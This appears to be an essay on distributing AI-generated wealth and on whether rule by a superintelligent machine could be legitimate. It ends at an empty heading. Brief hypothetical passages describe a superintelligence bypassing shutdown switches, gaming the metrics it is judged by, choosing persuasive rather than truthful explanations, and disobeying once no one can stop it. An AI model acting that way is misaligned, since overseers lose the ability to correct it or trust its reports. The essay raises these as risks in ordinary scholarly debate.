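A sovereign wealth fund makes the state a shareholder. The state can then vote against a decision at a company's annual meeting without passing a law, and it receives dividends even if the company moves abroad. Alaska's fund, which has more than $89 billion, used its returns to pay each resident $1,000 in 2025, while Norway's uses them to help pay for public services. Citizens still depend on whoever runs the fund, and a government can change the fund's rules.

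Universal basic capital removes that intermediary, since each citizen owns shares and collects the dividends. If people may sell their shares, someone who needs cash this month may give up a lifetime of dividends. Shares without votes give citizens no control, and even with votes, ten million people with a few shares each may struggle to act together. Trammell and Ho therefore allow that an active, democratically run fund could give citizens more real influence than shares in their own names.

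People could buy capital with a basic income, but there are three reasons for the state to hand it out directly. People may save too little or invest badly. A large fund may invest more cheaply than millions of small savers. Wide ownership may also protect everyone, including those who don't own much, from a few people who could turn their machines into political power. This last reason is the strongest in an automated society, because a citizen who spends her whole payment instead of investing some of it weakens her neighbours' protection as well as her own.

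The last scheme in Trammell and Ho's ordering gives each citizen some physical equipment and a device that can direct it, shut it down or even destroy it. Suppose a million households each control one generator on the national grid. If the government stopped their income, they could switch the generators off, much as workers go on strike. But criminals might steal the devices, and panicking households could cut off power to hospitals. Trammell and Ho acknowledge the immense risks and offer the idea mainly to show how far control over capital could go. A superintelligence that ran the grid might also learn to bypass the switches.

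The place of a share of computing power in the ordering depends on its terms. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested in 2024 that everyone might receive a slice of a future model's computing capacity to use, sell or give away. OpenAI's 2026 paper makes the milder argument that access to AI should spread as literacy and electricity did, according to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*. People would own capital if they owned the chips, but would depend on the data centre's operator if they had only a right to use them. A share set as a fixed number of operations would lose value as computing got cheaper, while a fixed percentage of all computing power would grow with the machine economy.

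### The American proposals of 2026

OpenAI's "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age", published on 6 April 2026, proposes a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and pay the returns directly to citizens. It does not specify where the fund's money would come from. The Decoder reports that the paper also calls for higher taxes on large capital gains, taxes "related to automated labor" and trials of a four-day week at full pay. Futurism objects that the fund would tie people's welfare to the booms and busts of the technology industry, when the government could expand unemployment insurance instead. Investing in the wider economy would reduce that risk but not remove it. In an announcement of the same title, updated on 9 June, OpenAI called the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and said that it had received more than 400 responses and was reviewing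 candidates for research grants.

Altman first pitched a public stake to Trump in early 2025, according to Fortune (2026). By early July 2026 the talks concerned a 5% stake in OpenAI, worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation of $852 billion, according to The Next Web (2026). OpenAI wanted other AI companies to give similar stakes, but a person familiar with the talks told Axios they were "very preliminary" (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026). Anthropic had by then published its own paper arguing for "universal pre-distributive capital accounts", which would give people assets in advance instead of redistributing income later. Trammell and Ho's term for this is universal basic capital.

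President Trump had already welcomed the idea of public stakes in early June, when he told reporters that it "almost becomes a partnership with the American public" and would make people rich, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). Fortune reported that the discussions were about companies giving up shares voluntarily, and that one possible use of the returns was to pay dividends to American households. Industry supporters had stakes of 1% to 5% in mind. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism existed for handing such stakes to the public.

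Senator Bernie Sanders wants a compulsory and much larger transfer. The summary of his *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* describes a one-time tax of 50% of a company's equity, payable in shares. The tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics, and to new companies once they reached that size. Companies with other lines of business would have to split them off. A seven-member commission would vote the shares. The president would nominate its members from a list supplied by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year.

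Under the bill, a company that moved abroad would still owe the tax if its managers stayed in the United States or most of its shareholders remained the same. To find companies that hid their sales, the bill would require any customer who bought more than $25 million of AI products or services to report the purchase to the tax authorities.

#### How much people would receive

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, estimates that the fund could start by paying everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The arithmetic is right, since a 5% payout from $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of some 340 million people. But those payments would use nearly all of the payout, leaving very little for the health care, education and housing that the fund is also meant to support.

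If the government held 5% of the same companies instead of 50%, the same payout rule would give each person about $103 a year. A 5% stake in OpenAI alone would give each person about $6. Voluntary stakes of 1% to 5% would therefore provide something like a small bonus, and the companies would have to become many times more valuable before the payments could replace a wage.

Raising the cash could also reduce the public's ownership. Many AI companies pay little or nothing in dividends, so a fund that owed 5% a year might have to sell shares. If it sold a twentieth of its holding every year, its 50% stake would shrink to about 30% in ten years. The public would be giving up control of the machines in exchange for income from them. The bill's supporters say that the companies, not the government, would bear the loss if AI shares fell. The government would not have paid for its shares, but a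 fall would still shrink the fund and the annual payment.

#### Conflicts of interest and political control

A government with shares in an AI company has a financial reason to let it grow. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that a 2% stake in a company worth $3 trillion would be worth $60 billion. If officials blocked a dangerous model and the shares fell by a tenth, the government would lose $6 billion with a 2% stake and $150 billion with a 50% stake. Sanders's plan therefore creates a larger conflict of interest than Trump's, though it also gives the commission a duty to promote public safety and enough votes to act on it.

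Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, warns that the bill would give the government major control over the companies and an incentive never to let them fail. The bill forbids using the fund's money for bailouts, but Congress could still pay for them with other money. A president who wanted to control the technology might also try to take over the commission, since he would need only four loyal commissioners to direct half the votes in every large American AI company. The bill's limits on party membership and conflicts of interest would make this harder, as long as Congress and the courts enforced them.

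The government's existing investments already raise some of these concerns. It held stakes in 41 companies by around the end of November 2026, according to a Cato Institute count cited in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Tad DeHaven, an analyst at the institute, compares the government to a referee with a stake in one of the teams. Trump was also considering a government stake in the chipmaker Nvidia, in which he personally holds shares worth tens of millions of dollars. The White House says outside institutions manage his investments independently.

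The holdings also show how unsteady income from shares could be. The government paid $8.9 billion for its stake in the chipmaker Intel. Its value rose to $61 billion and then fell to about $41 billion within weeks, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. The stake is still an excellent investment, but a household living on the returns would want the fund to smooth its payments over several years.

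#### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

None of these plans was in force in December. CBS News lists no federal stake in OpenAI or Anthropic. In late November, Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* still cited only July reports that Altman had discussed OpenAI's 5% offer. The ideas in the OpenAI and Anthropic papers remained company proposals. When Sanders released his bill in June, Roll Call (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats won control of Congress in November, but unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress begins, so Sanders would have to reintroduce his. It would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The legislation Sanders has said he will revive in January is a separate bill to ban superintelligence, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

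### Countries with no AI company

Sanders argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that because AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge, "the wealth it generates must benefit humanity", but his fund would pay only Americans. OpenAI's paper also focuses on the United States, though it says solutions must ultimately be global. Someone in Malawi who may have contributed to the same training data would receive nothing from either plan.

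Companies would pay token taxes to the government of the country where the customer is. Irwin and colleagues regard this as one of the main advantages of these taxes, since few countries have leading AI companies or many advanced chips. But the revenue depends on how much people can spend. If 50 million people spend an average of $20 a year on AI, a 10% tax raises $100 million, or $2 per person. A country may need the money most when its people have lost their wages and can spend even less.

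Powerful countries could also resist the tax. When European governments taxed digital services, most of which came from American companies, the United States threatened tariffs against those that refused to withdraw the tax. Irwin and colleagues suggest that groups of countries act together, as the European Union did with its privacy and AI laws. A large bloc would be much harder to punish. If a small country acted alone, an AI company might leave its market.

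Shares offer a larger possible gain. A government can buy them in foreign companies, as Norway's fund does, and collect dividends without hosting data centres. Suppose a country of 50 million people invests $5 billion, or $100 a person. If the shares become fifty times as valuable, each person's part is worth $5,000, and paying out 5% a year gives everyone $250 a year. If AI falls short of expectations, the country loses some of its savings but probably keeps its jobs. Korinek and Lockwood value public shareholdings as insurance that pays most when wages collapse. But the country has to buy early, while it still has wages to tax, and a poor government would be taking the money from clinics and schools.

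Foreign owners would depend on the host government, as in Bostrom's plan for global investment in AGI. That government could raise taxes on dividends or seize the shares, and a small shareholder nation could do little about it. Foreign aid and payments promised by companies could reach people whose governments own no shares. If a rich country gave a constant percentage of its income and its economy grew tenfold, its aid would grow tenfold. But the recipients would have no vote on the amount, and a donor country or company could stop paying whenever its voters or owners lost interest.

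## What would stay scarce, and who could claim it

A donor's generosity would matter less if machines made everything so cheap that nobody needed donations. The philosopher David Hume argued in 1751 that rules about property have a point only when goods are somewhat scarce. If nature supplied everything people could want, they would have no reason to divide up land, just as they have none to divide up air now. When goods are extremely scarce, as after a shipwreck, people take whatever keeps them alive, regardless of who owns it. John Rawls built on this idea and used the term "circumstances of justice" for the conditions between these extremes, in which goods are moderately scarce and people make conflicting claims on them.

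If Hume was right, a superintelligence might end disputes over distribution by giving everybody enough. It could plausibly do this for bread, medicine and most manufactured goods. But machines can't make more of everything, and people who have plenty of these goods may compete even harder for the ones that stay scarce.

### What growth can't multiply

Suppose ten people own 1 million coins each and all want the only building plot with a view of the sea. The keenest buyer would give half her wealth for it, and the next keenest would give 40%. At an auction, the keenest buyer gets it for just over 400,000 coins. If machines make all ten people a hundred times richer and their tastes stay the same, she pays just over 40 million. The seller earns far more, but still only one of the ten gets the plot.

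Relative wealth therefore matters just as much after the boom as before it. Suppose one of the ten owns ten times as much as each of the others. The keenest of the others would give up half her fortune, or 500,000, for the plot, but he can outbid her with 600,000, which is only 6% of his. A planner could instead draw lots, or let each of the ten have the plot for about five weeks a year. Either might be fairer, but neither would increase the total time they could spend by the sea.

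Machines could build islands with new beaches, or simulate a view that nobody could tell from a real one. This would satisfy people who like looking at water, but not someone who wants the bay where she grew up. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, expects land on Earth and authentic old objects to soar in value if people spread through the universe. He doesn't think owning more of them would be a particularly harmful kind of inequality.

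Status, by contrast, is scarce because it is a positional good, one whose value depends on having more of it than others. The economist Fred Hirsch developed this idea in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). If a machine gave everyone in town a medal for the best garden, the medals would confer no status. The town could hold more contests, so that one person is the best gardener and another the best baker, but not everyone could win the contest they care about most.

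Political influence is also scarce. In a town of 10,000 voters, each has a ten-thousandth of the vote, and one person's share can rise only if somebody else's falls. Influence matters more than gardens do, because people with enough of it can change the rules for distributing everything else.

Energy and matter are plentiful but finite. People now use about 2 × 10¹³ watts, while the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere carries about 1.7 × 10¹⁷. Capturing 5% of it would give each of eight billion people about a million watts, more than 400 times what they use today. But if energy use doubled every year, it would exceed all of that sunlight within 14 years, and further growth would require resources from space.

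### How abundance could make sharing cheap

Many wants are much easier to satisfy. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) ask in which direction superintelligence should move people's views on policy, wherever those views start, and don't argue for any one theory of justice. They call this a "vector field" approach, after the mathematical function that assigns an arrow to every point.

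Most considerations favour more sharing. Suppose a government could give everyone on Earth $40,000 a year and excellent health care by spending 5% of world output. People who oppose a basic income today because it would cost a lot and discourage work would have much less reason to oppose this one. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that world output would have to grow 50- to 75-fold to make this possible, which takes about six doublings. Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, so at that pace it would take about two centuries. They cite Robin Hanson's estimate that an economy with human-level machine intelligence could double every year or even every month.

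They call a value "resource-satiable" if a limited amount of resources can satisfy it almost completely. The table applies the idea to examples, most of which aren't theirs.

| Want | Could a tiny fraction of an enormous economy satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| Food, a decent home and health care for everyone | Yes |
| Saving a rare species | Yes, unless somebody else wants its habitat |
| A particular house by the sea | Only for whoever gets it |
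| Being richer than one's neighbours | No, because they can't all be richer than each other |
| As many years of life or as much computing power as possible | No, because more resources always help |

A powerful person's slight goodwill may be enough to satisfy easy wants. Suppose a planner cares mainly about cheap meat and very little about animals. While the country is poor, the planner allows factory farming. Once the country is rich enough, a ban costs almost nothing, so even very slight concern for animals justifies it. A planner with no concern for animals would still allow factory farming. Bostrom and colleagues therefore think it matters most that generosity is above zero, and they call this minimum "epsilon-magnanimity", after the Greek letter mathematicians use for a tiny quantity. If an extremely rich state gave foreigners 0.1% of its output instead of nothing, it might transform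 their lives, while going from 0.1% to 10% might matter much less.

The argument applies only where cost is the sole reason anyone would oppose giving people what they want. A ruler who disliked a religious minority wouldn't become more generous towards it just because generosity cost little.

### Claims in space

Even the vast resources in space could be scarce, because the claims on them could be vast too. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids nations to claim sovereignty over the Moon and other celestial bodies. According to the Space Settlement Institute's *Who Legally Owns the Land When SpaceX Builds a City*, the treaty does not rule out private property. The institute campaigns for a law that would let settlements claim and resell the land around their bases, so it has an interest in that reading. Some lawyers think the ban covers private claims too, since a private title is worth little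 without a state to uphold it.

Some people worry that a few very long-lived people will end up owning most of space. In the version Alexander discusses in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, AI does all the work and gives every investor equally good advice. All fortunes then grow at the same rate, so whoever is rich when superintelligence arrives stays ahead indefinitely. Alexander thinks voters might well tax such owners until the gap closed. He also points out that the galaxy has about 400 billion stars, which is more than 130 million for each of the roughly 3,000 billionaires. An owner would need many other people to settle that many stars. He might have to attract them with good conditions, or fill his planets with his own descendants and treat them well.

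In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Alexander goes further and claims that people would be fine even under oligarchs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, so Alexander jokes that the worst case is owning a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* replies that wealth beyond a certain point, which Alexander treats as a luxury, would still determine how long people live. A thousand galaxies contain roughly a thousand times as much usable energy as one, and energy powers the computers on which people might one day run their minds. Someone with a single galaxy would therefore die about a thousand times sooner than someone with a thousand. Extra years do differ from extra bathrooms, but it is hard to judge how much worse off a person is with a billion years than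 with a trillion. A stronger objection to Alexander's joke is that everyone else would depend on the owners' goodwill.

The essay responds to *AI 2040*, a plan for delaying superintelligence until 2040. The group behind *AI 2027* released the plan in July 2026, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), and Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) summarises it. The plan includes a "citizen's dividend" that rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. In its epilogue, people receive claims on space that they can sell, and the wealthy may buy up other people's galaxies.

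*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* compares this with Russia in the 1990s, where citizens received shares of state companies and largely sold them cheaply, so that a few owners gained control within a decade. It proposes a thousand-year ban on selling, leasing or borrowing against the claims. A commenter under *AI 2040 Plan A* doubts that most people would sell, because if everyone held about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, there might not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority. Russians sold during an economic collapse, whereas the holders of these claims would already have a very large income. But the Russian comparison is still a fair warning about selling in ignorance, since nobody knows what a distant galaxy is worth.

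Owners would also need a way to protect what they had. News that someone had conquered a galaxy could take millions of years to reach neighbouring galaxies. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes that every spacecraft leaving the solar system carry a superintelligence that prevents theft and a few other grave harms on the spot. The superintelligence could also stop settlers from burning up resources in a race to claim the most stars. This would require extensive surveillance, and Forethought would probably oppose the idea without strong guarantees that the superintelligence would enforce only those few rules.

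### Digital minds

A planner who wants to give everyone an equal share must also decide who counts, including whether digital minds do. These are computer programs that can think, want things and perhaps feel. Nobody knows whether such programs could have moral claims, but Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, work out what would follow if they did.

The simplest difficulty is that digital minds could multiply much faster than humans. A human baby takes nine months to make and many years to raise, while a program can have a fully educated copy as soon as there is a computer to run it. Digital minds may also be cheaper to support, and fast computers could give them thousands of years of experience in one calendar year. Their designers might make them capable of more intense pleasures than the human brain evolved to have. Shulman and Bostrom call a being that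 gets far more welfare than a human from the same resources a "super-beneficiary". Robert Nozick imagined such a being in 1974 and called it a "utility monster", because maximising total welfare seems to require everyone else to sacrifice themselves to it.

Suppose a million people share 100 million units of income a day. A person needs 20 units a day to survive, and a digital mind needs 0.2. The table shows what happens as digital minds multiply, first if every mind gets the same income and then if income is proportional to need.

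| Digital minds | Income per mind with equal shares | Income as a multiple of need, if proportional to need |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 5.0 |
| 1 million | 50 | 5.0 |
| 4 million | 20 | 4.8 |
| 9 million | 10 | 4.6 |
| 400 million | 0.25 | 1.0 |

With equal shares, people are at the edge of survival once there are 4 million digital minds, which would take a year if there were 1,000 at first and their number doubled every month. Sharing by need delays this point until there are 400 million digital minds, when everyone has only just enough to live on. Maximising total welfare could be worst for people, since one unit keeps a person alive for 72 minutes and a digital mind for five days.

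The new minds could also work, so total income might grow with their number. Shulman and Bostrom expect this to help only until natural resources run short. After that, competition between copies could push wages down towards the cost of running a digital mind, too little for a human to live on. Copying would also threaten equal voting, because whoever could afford the most copies could win an election.

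One reply is to regulate copying. The law could require anyone who makes a new mind to set aside enough money to support it and to share their own vote with it. Shulman and Bostrom argue that this needn't discriminate against digital minds, since societies would surely also restrict human reproduction if people could make a baby every few minutes by putting garden waste into a machine. This is convincing as a rule for future copies, but it doesn't help those that already exist and had no say in their number.

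People could also claim priority for their own kind, much as states spend more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar reasoning to justify oppressing other groups. A digital colleague might also belong to a community more fully than a human stranger on another continent.

"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" suggests a compromise in which digital super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of all resources and people get 0.01%. If the economy had grown a million times larger, 0.01% of it would still be a hundred times today's total output. The digital minds would lose almost nothing by agreeing, but it would be hard to hold them to the agreement once they vastly outnumbered people. Designers could create minds that wanted to keep it, but it's doubtful whether consent counts for much when people engineered it.

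Other critics question how strong the claims are. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that Shulman and Bostrom confuse one being that outweighs a human with many beings that do so together. The difference matters to anyone who thinks that many small claims can't add up to override one person's claim to stay alive. In a survey by Caviola and Saad (2025), *Futures with Digital Minds*, one reason given for not expecting super-beneficiaries soon was that developers have no commercial motive to build them, since they may prefer many smaller and cheaper systems. But a large number of digital minds would still shrink each share if goods were divided equally.

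Digital minds might also be hard to count. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) notes that it is difficult to tell where one ends and another begins. A program that talks to a thousand users at once might be one claimant, a thousand or none.

### Purpose without work

A machine can give someone a piano, lessons and plenty of time to practise, but it can't easily give her the experience of being needed. The philosopher John Danaher, in *Automation and Utopia* (2019), welcomes the end of paid work because he thinks most jobs are bad for the people who do them. He worries more that people will lose many of their chances to achieve something that matters outside work if machines also make the discoveries and solve the social problems.

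Danaher's answer relies heavily on games. A golfer could drop the ball into the hole by hand, but she accepts rules that make the task harder because she wants the challenge. A machine that plays better doesn't spoil her game, any more than a car spoils a marathon. Mountaineers also choose unnecessary difficulty, and few people deny that climbing a mountain is an achievement just because a helicopter could reach the top. This is a reason to doubt critics who may find a life of games trivial.

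In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom points out that machines could undermine leisure as well as jobs. Someone who exercises to stay healthy has no reason to go to the gym if a pill works better, and a parent may wonder whether a robot would raise the child more skilfully. Some purposes would survive because only a particular person can fulfil them. A daughter who promised to tend her father's grave hasn't kept her promise if she sends a robot. People can also give each other purposes, as when a choir that wants only human voices needs another tenor.

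A planner could try to create purpose by leaving useful work undone. It might keep a hospital short of robots so that volunteers felt needed, but patients would get worse care. It would do better to provide halls and free time and let people form their own choirs. Unlike the sea-view plot, purpose can be had by one person without being taken from another. But some people would have much more trouble finding it than others, and extra income might not help them.

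### Agreeing on shares beforehand

The most radical proposal for dividing wealth in advance is artificial superintelligence (ASI) socialism. The state would take over all capital shortly before superintelligence arrived, then hand control to the machine under a constitution requiring it to give people good and roughly equal lives. Its supporters argue that unequal rewards are useful mainly because they encourage people to work and invest, and that machines wouldn't need this encouragement. If superintelligent capitalism could produce a million times today's output, a socialist system only 1% as efficient would still produce 10,000 times today's output.

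That is a good reason not to worry much about efficiency afterwards. Beforehand, investors who expected to lose everything might stop investing or move their assets abroad, and nobody would know exactly which date counted as "shortly before". A more serious objection is that the plan would equalise incomes by giving all political power to a ruler that no one could challenge. It also assumes that the machine could work out which distribution is just, but people may disagree about justice even if they have all the facts.

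The case for agreeing in advance on a guaranteed minimum is better. Bostrom and colleagues argue that as long as nobody knows who will build superintelligence, almost everyone gains from insurance against being left out. They think most people would rather be sure of controlling their own lives than take a 10% chance of ruling ten people and a 90% chance of having no power. Fairness also supports a guarantee. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI shares the risk that it goes wrong, so she should share the benefit if it goes well. But insurance appeals less to those who expect to win, as the leading AI companies and their governments may already do.

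*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* warns that people who expect the division of wealth to freeze when AGI arrives will grab what they can beforehand and resist safety measures that might slow them down. It suggests allocating only the nearest thousand light-years at first and deciding on more distant regions later. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* also favours putting off decisions about space. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander would start with the AI companies. If their new structures turned out as badly as he expected, he would try to push them back towards OpenAI's model of about 2020, which capped investors' returns at 100 times their investment and gave the rest to a nonprofit. He sees little chance for a wealth tax before superintelligence arrives, but thinks voters may be much keener on one when they face immortal, unemployed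 plutocrats. He therefore mentions another option, which is to make sure that government is still democratic by then.

All these plans assume that human agreements would still be binding. *On Owning Galaxies* attributes the belief that property rights will survive superintelligence to a lack of imagination. If it is right, a treaty promising equal shares may be as worthless as a share certificate.

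Even parties who trusted each other would have to decide whom the agreement covered. If it covered only people alive when it was signed, a child born a year later would depend on what her parents chose to give her. If it promised an equal share to every future mind, people could increase their family's portion by making copies of themselves.

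## Whether rule by a superior machine could be legitimate

An agreement on shares would need an enforcer, and a machine strong enough to enforce it against everyone would in effect be a government. As most philosophers use the word, a legitimate government has a right to give orders, not just the power to make people obey. A kidnapper doesn't acquire a right to command his captives by feeding them well. It is an open question whether a machine would acquire that right if it fed everyone well, kept every promise and ruled better than people ever have.

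### The argument from results

The simplest case for machine rule has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A government's right to rule depends only on its results.
2. A sufficiently advanced machine would produce better and fairer results than any government of people.
3. So the machine should rule.

Many people who dislike the conclusion accept something close to premise 1. They defend democracy on the grounds that democracies tend to respect human rights, settle conflicts peacefully and grow rich. In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman tests this defence with an imaginary ruler, the algocrat, which has read everything people have ever digitised, including criticism of that record's biases. It knows what citizens want but doesn't have to give it to them. If most residents of a town opposed a refugee hostel, a system built to satisfy preferences would block it, while the algocrat would first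 judge whether their wish deserved any weight.

Lechterman accepts that today's AI is biased and open to hacking. But he argues that if engineers solved such problems, anyone who valued democracy only for its results would have to consider handing power to the algocrat a moral obligation.

Other philosophers value democracy as part of social equality, whatever its results. They argue that giving some people more power than others implies that those people are wiser or worthier, so a society of equals has to give everyone the same say. Lechterman doubts that this defence works against the algocrat either, because nobody could seriously deny its intellectual superiority and it wouldn't live among people with the privileges of a duke or a party boss. Its subjects would also be equal in power, since none of them would have any.

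That answer works only if no person controls the machine, because whoever chose the algocrat's design, repaired it and decided when to replace it would rank above everyone else. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) also cites the philosopher Thomas Christiano's stricter idea of equality, that institutions must treat people as equals in a way those people can recognise. A woman who loses her home because of the algocrat's decision may have been treated equally but have no way to tell. Social equality is a weaker argument against an algocrat than against a king, but Lechterman abandons it too quickly.

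### Being right and being in charge

The philosopher David Estlund disputes premise 1. He uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for inferring that someone has a right to command because they know better. For example, a nutritionist may know what Omar should eat, but that does not give her the right to lock his fridge.

Wisconsin's supreme court drew a similar line in *State v. Loomis* in 2016. It let judges keep using COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, as long as the program only informed a sentence and did not determine it. The court also required warnings about the program's limits. Rost reads this as Estlund's distinction in practice. However, later research found that COMPAS predicted no better than untrained volunteers with very little information, so the court never had to consider a program that was clearly better than a judge.

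A supporter of machine rule can reply that Omar's diet is his own business, while public decisions bind people who disagree with them under any system. If a valley needs a dam and has two possible sites for it, somebody will lose a farm either way. Since someone has to rule, the supporter argues, it should be the most competent candidate. This is a fair answer to the fridge example, but it adds the premise that rulers should be chosen for competence. Voting rests on a rival idea, that people who must all live with a decision should have an equal part in making it. People who disagree about what counts as a good result will also disagree about who is competent to produce one.

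Premise 2 is hard to establish, even for a machine of enormous ability. Judging whether results are better and fairer requires a measure, and different measures rank the same distributions differently. Someone independent also has to check the machine's results against that measure. Suppose the machine reports that national well-being has risen by 12% on an index of 4,000 variables that it designed. Rost argues that checking this result requires knowing whether the index captures what people care about, and only the machine may be clever enough to know that. A supporter can point instead to cruder signs such as infant deaths, hunger and murders, which would show whether the machine's rule was a disaster but not whether it was the fairest government available.

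The political theorist Hélène Landemore disputes premise 2 on different grounds, arguing that many people with different ways of thinking decide better together than a single expert does. That is a good reason to prefer a parliament to a human genius. But Rost points out that her argument concerns minds of broadly the same kind. It may not apply to a machine far more capable than all of them combined.

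### Authority as a service

Joseph Raz's theory of authority is more favourable to rule by a machine. On his view, an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. Suppose forty farmers share a river during a drought. Each has good reason not to run it dry, but none can work out how much water to take. A machine that sets quotas helps all of them, so its orders can have authority even if no farmer could follow the calculation, as long as they can judge its record.

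Rost considers this the most promising route to legitimate machine government, but he sees two obstacles. Judging the record means comparing it with what would have happened otherwise, which is hard after twenty years because the farmers will have changed their crops and sold their old pumps. A very capable machine could also influence the figures they judge it by. If they look at the river's level in August, the machine can keep that level high in ways that harm the fish in May.

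The comparison would be much easier if a neighbouring valley still managed its own water. That is a reason to hand over water management one valley at a time and to let some valleys keep it permanently. This approach won't help with a decision that the whole world can make only once, such as whether to release an engineered organism into the oceans.

Raz's test also applies to one matter at a time, so a machine that gains legitimate authority to allocate water does not thereby gain authority to run the schools. In some matters, a farmer may have more reason to decide for himself, such as when choosing a wife, even if a machine would choose better. The test therefore supports a machine with a particular job and a record people can inspect, a much more limited role than an algocrat's.

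### Reasons that citizens can follow

John Rawls argued that the use of political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse, for reasons they can all follow.

Rost distinguishes two ways a machine might fail this test. Its reasoning may be opaque, either because people lack the tools to inspect it or because a company keeps it secret, as the maker of COMPAS did. Better tools or a law could fix that. Or the reasoning may be incomprehensible, so that people could see every step and still not understand it. A judge's 200-page opinion is difficult, but a diligent reader can understand it. Rost expects a superintelligence's reasoning to usually be incomprehensible, because the machine would lose its advantage if it were limited to reasoning people could follow.

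That is probably too pessimistic, because an answer can be very hard to find but easy to check. No person could draw up the best timetable for 5,000 trains, but anyone with a computer can confirm that no two trains need the same track at the same moment. Rawls's principle also concerns the essentials of a constitution, not every decision made under it. Few citizens understand a central bank's models, but they can still see whether the bank has taken control of the courts.

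The difficulty remains for decisions that people cannot check beforehand or in time. Suppose the machine closes a region's mines because it predicts that they would contribute to a war in sixty years. It could give the miners a simple explanation, but if it understands people well, it can also work out which explanation they will find most convincing. The miners would have no way of knowing whether they had heard the real one.

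### Rules of one's own making

Lechterman reports that some philosophers think that even if the machine passed all these tests, its subjects would still lack something, because they could no longer see their social world as their own work. Residents who argued for a year about a new park, for example, may be fonder of it than they would be of a better one they had no part in planning.

One voter among forty million has almost no influence on the result, however, so it's unclear how much of a modern state any citizen has made. Lechterman himself is unsure how strong the argument is, and he thinks many people might give up their part in government for a large reduction in injustice. They might be right to, if the injustice was slavery or famine. The argument is much stronger where people can take part, as in a school, a village or a trade union, and a machine could leave those alone while it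 dealt with pandemics.

The physicist César Hidalgo has proposed giving citizens a bigger share in making the laws by replacing politicians with personal bots, each trained on one citizen's views, which would negotiate legislation among themselves. Lechterman objects that this leaves out public debate, in which people have to give reasons and sometimes find that their own are bad. A bot trained on what someone thought last year would represent those views faithfully but give the person no occasion to reconsider them. Jürgen Habermas held that legitimate law comes from such discussion among free and equal citizens. On his view, rule by a machine would be illegitimate however good its laws were, because the machine isn't one of the citizens.

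### Why a friendly machine might still be a master

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that this would be a disaster even if the computers were kind owners. He relies on Philip Pettit's theory of freedom, in which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces it to follow the interests of those affected, as they themselves see them.

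The definition concerns the capacity to interfere, so a master dominates even if he never gives an order. A dog with a kind owner can roam the house only as long as the owner allows it. A superintelligence could overrule people whenever it chose, and nothing would force it to respect their interests, so it would dominate them even if it were friendly. Democratic governments also interfere with people, but citizens can challenge their decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow the government.

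Sparrow also applies Pettit's "eyeball test" of whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. He expects that people under a superintelligence would try to please it as pets try to please their owners. He concludes that concern for human freedom is a strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence.

#### A machine that could not want to harm people

Sparrow considers two versions of a machine that is certain never to turn against people. If it merely never wants to harm them, they are still at its mercy, because it could harm them if it wanted to. If its design makes such a wish impossible, people keep their freedom. But he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that a system with one would count as genuinely intelligent. The machine's fixed idea of people's interests might also come to differ from their own.

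In the second version, the machine is like a dam, which could drown the town below it but doesn't dominate anyone, because it has no will. The people to worry about are then the engineers, who would have decided what counts as harm for every later generation.

#### A machine that only carries out decisions

If people choose the goals and the machine only finds the best way to achieve them, the machine resembles a very good civil service. Sparrow thinks this argument has some merit but is not sufficient. A machine that nobody can stop is free to disobey, so people would still depend on its goodwill. Instructions also leave gaps, and the hospital ministry that forgot to define survival let its machine decide who got a bed. A perfectly obedient machine could even be worse for minorities, since it would fully enforce a cruel law that human officials might quietly resist.

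#### A machine that people can dismiss

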